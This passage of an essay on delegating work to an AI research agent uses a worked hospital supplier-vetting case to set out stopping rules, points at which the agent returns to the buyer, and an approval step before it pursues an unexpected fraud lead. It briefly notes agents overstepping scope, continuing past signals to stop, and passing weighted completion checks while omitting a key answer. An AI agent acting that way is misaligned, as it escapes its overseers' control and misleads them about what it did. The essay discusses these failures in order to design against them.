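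The Army's doctrine assumes that collectors are scarce. A brigade has few drones and must choose what they look at, whereas anyone can start another search for a few dollars. The buyer in this case still needs to rank and limit her questions, because search accounts for only 15% of the cost and her colleague has to check the results. If the agent produced 240 statements instead of 60, her colleague would need 56 hours, or eight working days, to check them all. The LTIOV would then move from 25 March to 19 March, even without counting weekends.

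Tomašev and colleagues also describe human expertise as a possible bottleneck, because people find errors harder to spot when they check long chains of reasoning or switch between tasks. The colleague could save time by checking only a sample, or by using a second agent to compare the statements with their sources. Somebody would still have to judge which mistakes could change the decision.

### When the agent returns to the buyer

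The buyer does not want to approve every click. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that confirming every action can remove the value of delegating, and suggests asking for human judgement where it would change the decision. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in a version the company has since replaced, warned that too many trivial requests could teach users to approve everything automatically. So the brief tells the agent to come back only:

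- before the first search, with a short plan and a list of anything unclear in the brief;
- when it wants to do something on the "ask first" list;
- when a source it needs refuses access, or two sources disagree on a point that could change the decision;
- when it finds something important that none of the four questions covers.

While the agent waits, it continues with other permitted work and never treats silence as approval. Some software already supports this kind of pause. In A2A, a system for passing tasks between agents, a task can enter an "input-required" state and continue once a reply arrives. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* found no general protocol for bringing people into an agent's work across different institutions.

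The stopping rule has four parts. The agent stops and reports as soon as one of these happens:

1. It has answered all four questions, where "not found", with a list of the places it searched, counts as an answer, and has used or given up its hour of open reading.
2. It has spent $150 or six hours.
3. It is noon on 25 March.
4. The buyer tells it to stop.

The agent posts each answer as soon as it has one, so the buyer can end the run early. Suppose that after three answers she puts the chance of failure at 70%. For the last answer to bring this down to 12%, it would have to be about 17 times as likely for a sound supplier as for a failing one. The absence of a recall notice is much weaker evidence than that, so for this decision she may as well stop. The buyer must decide this herself, because an agent that could end its work whenever it reached high confidence might stop too soon.

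Researchers have put similar rules into software. *ScopeAct* (2026) describes a phone-operating system in which a supervising agent gives another agent one small goal at a time, with a completion condition such as a saved expense appearing on the screen. The second agent is interrupted after 12 actions even if it has not finished, but control then returns to the supervising agent, not to a person.

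In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a contract ends when any one of its budgets runs out, even if money or time remains in the others. Whether it counts as fulfilled depends on a weighted score:

w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ ≥ θ,

where φᵢ is 1 if the agent met condition i and 0 if it did not, wᵢ is the weight of that condition, and θ is the pass mark. This would be risky for the pump brief. If the four questions had equal weights of 0.25 and the pass mark were 0.7, an agent could pass after answering any three. The missing answer might be the one that showed the supplier was about to stop making parts. The buyer therefore asks for all four answers and accepts an honest "not found".

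### The agent finds signs of fraud

Three hours into the run, while searching the court index for unpaid debts, the agent finds a claim by a former finance clerk alleging that the supplier recorded sales of pumps it never shipped. None of the four questions covers this, but it may matter more than any of them, because if the clerk is right, the clean accounts that answered the first question may be false.

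A keen investigator might look up the clerk's history, call the supplier's other customers or try to find its shipping records. The brief lets the agent finish reading the public document it has open, but it must then stop and send the buyer a message such as this:

> A court claim dated 2 March alleges that the supplier recorded sales of pumps it never shipped. This lead falls outside the four questions, but if the allegation is true, the answer to question 1 is unreliable. The claim comes from the public court index and is one party's allegation. I have found no second source and no reply from the supplier, but I have read only the claim and have not searched further on this subject. I request a new requirement: "By 24 March, has the supplier or its auditor filed a reply to the claim or corrected the accounts?" I would check the court file and company register, which would cost $12 and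 take 30 minutes, within the existing budget. A reply is needed by 10:00 on 24 March.

The request separates reporting the lead from investigating it. Similarly, under the U.S. Army's procedure, staff may identify new requirements but present them to the commander for approval. Under the FBI's guidelines, an allegation can justify a limited inquiry, though the person who finds the allegation should not decide alone how far the inquiry goes.

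The buyer then tests the new question the same way she tested the first. Suppose the four answers would otherwise leave the chance of failure at 5.3%, and she thinks such a claim is six times as likely against a failing supplier as against a sound one. The odds of failure rise from 0.04 to 0.72 to 0.24 to 0.72, or a 25% chance. This is above 12%, so the lead alone would change her decision from renewing to switching. A convincing reply from the supplier could change it back, so the new question is worth asking. The real risk may be higher than 25%, because the 5.3% relied partly on the accounts now in doubt.

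She approves only the search of the court file and the register. She also asks the hospital's lawyer to write openly to the supplier. If no reply comes in time, she could try to extend the old contract by a month, which would move the decision to the end of April and give her a new LTIOV.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) sets out a similar rule in general terms. The agent acts freely inside a "delegation envelope", asks at the boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone else or does nothing. In one version, it acts only if

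P(a is authorised) ≥ α(R(a)),

where a is the action, R(a) is how serious it is, and α is a threshold that never falls as R(a) rises. The agent might need to be 60% sure before opening another news story and 99% sure before writing to the clerk, for example. The formula is sensible, but if the agent estimates the probability itself, an overconfident agent will still go too far. This is why the buyer bans contact outright and withholds an email account.

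The 2025 version of the Model Spec closely fits the fraud case. A model had to keep to the agreed scope even when going further seemed to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would greatly improve the result, it had to tell the user and ask. It also could not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, so it could not report the supplier to the police on its own initiative. Mowshowitz writes that under the October 2026 version, a model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity she might want.

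Tomašev and colleagues handle surprises mainly through "adaptive coordination", in which whoever delegated the task watches for trouble and may change the plan or give the work to another agent partway through. They also want contracts to allow renegotiation after unforeseen outside events. They list nine kinds of event that might lead to such a change, including a cancelled task, an overspent budget and an unresponsive agent. The list also includes a new, higher-priority task, which could result from an important discovery that nobody asked for, but it doesn't include the discovery itself. A list for investigative agents probably should, because discoveries are part of what people use these agents for.

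Waiting for the buyer's approval delays the agent by only a few hours here, because she is at work and the claim will still be in the court index tomorrow. But a website's owner might delete evidence before she replies, so she could let the agent save a copy of any public page it has already opened. The agent should also send any lead about patients in immediate danger to the hospital's safety officer without waiting for approval, since the officer can decide whether to withdraw the pumps.

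None of this works if the agent fails to recognise the lead. In the *AgentAbstain* tests, agents often continued after seeing a reason to stop in a tool's output. An agent might also note "one court claim, not a debt" and move on, which would be correct under question 2 but wouldn't help the hospital. The stated purpose and the hour of open reading should make this less likely, but nobody has measured by how much.

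### How the brief compares with published proposals

Baum and colleagues divide a "normative agenda" into purposes, authorisation boundaries, considerations for cases the rules don't settle, and triggers for bringing in a person. The 2025 Model Spec suggests a more compact record with fields for allowed tools, latest time, maximum cost, constraints on tools, and additional details. Tomašev and colleagues require a final specification to define at least roles, resource limits, how often the agent reports progress, and the certificates that prove it can do the job.

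The comparison below is not from any of these works. The last column covers only experiments on AI agents and language models.

| Part of the pump brief | Nearest published field | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Purposes (Baum and colleagues); broader purpose (commander's intent) | None |
| Decision and value of the answer | Complexity floor (Tomašev and colleagues) | None |
| Rival answers and indicators | None close | None |
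| Check of existing files | None close | None |
| Scope and exact names in the questions | Completion conditions (*ScopeAct*) | Fairly good: removing scope or terms lowered scores |
| Length and form of the report | Success criteria (*Agent Contracts*) | Weaker: removing preferences usually mattered less |
| LTIOV | Latest time (OpenAI) | None |
| Sources and methods, with access limits | Authorisation boundaries (Baum and colleagues); allowed tools (OpenAI) | None for this design; incidents show that written rules and access limits can both fail |
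| Budget | Six ceilings (*Bounded Agents*); maximum cost (OpenAI) | Partial: extra searches stopped helping on short factual questions |
| Return points | Triggers for bringing in a person (Baum and colleagues) | Partial: coding agents did better when they could ask questions |
| "Not found" as an answer | None close | Some: permission to decline helped on unanswerable questions |
| Request to pursue a lead | Approval for a wider scope (OpenAI); renegotiation (Tomašev and colleagues) | None for the procedure |

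The proposals match the brief best on permission, cost and control. Many of them concern agents that send messages, make bookings or operate software, where the main worry is a harmful action. *Toward a Science of Intent* includes conditions about evidence, but these help decide whether an action is allowed, not which answer is true. A research agent can stay within its permissions and still mislead the buyer by collecting only bad news about a sound supplier.

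Similar fields can work differently. *Agent Contracts* counts time from the start of the contract, while the LTIOV counts back from the decision. A six-hour limit is little use to the buyer if the agent starts on 29 March. The six ceilings in *Bounded Agents* include computing cost but leave out the largest expense in the pump case, the hours that people spend checking the results.

Baum and colleagues expect the person delegating to inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda for the next run. After the contract is settled, the buyer could add a fifth question about fraud claims to her template. But if she adds a question after every surprise, the template will slowly grow into something like the NSA's list of 200,000 things to find out. Each time she adds a question, she should look for one that has never changed a decision and consider dropping it.
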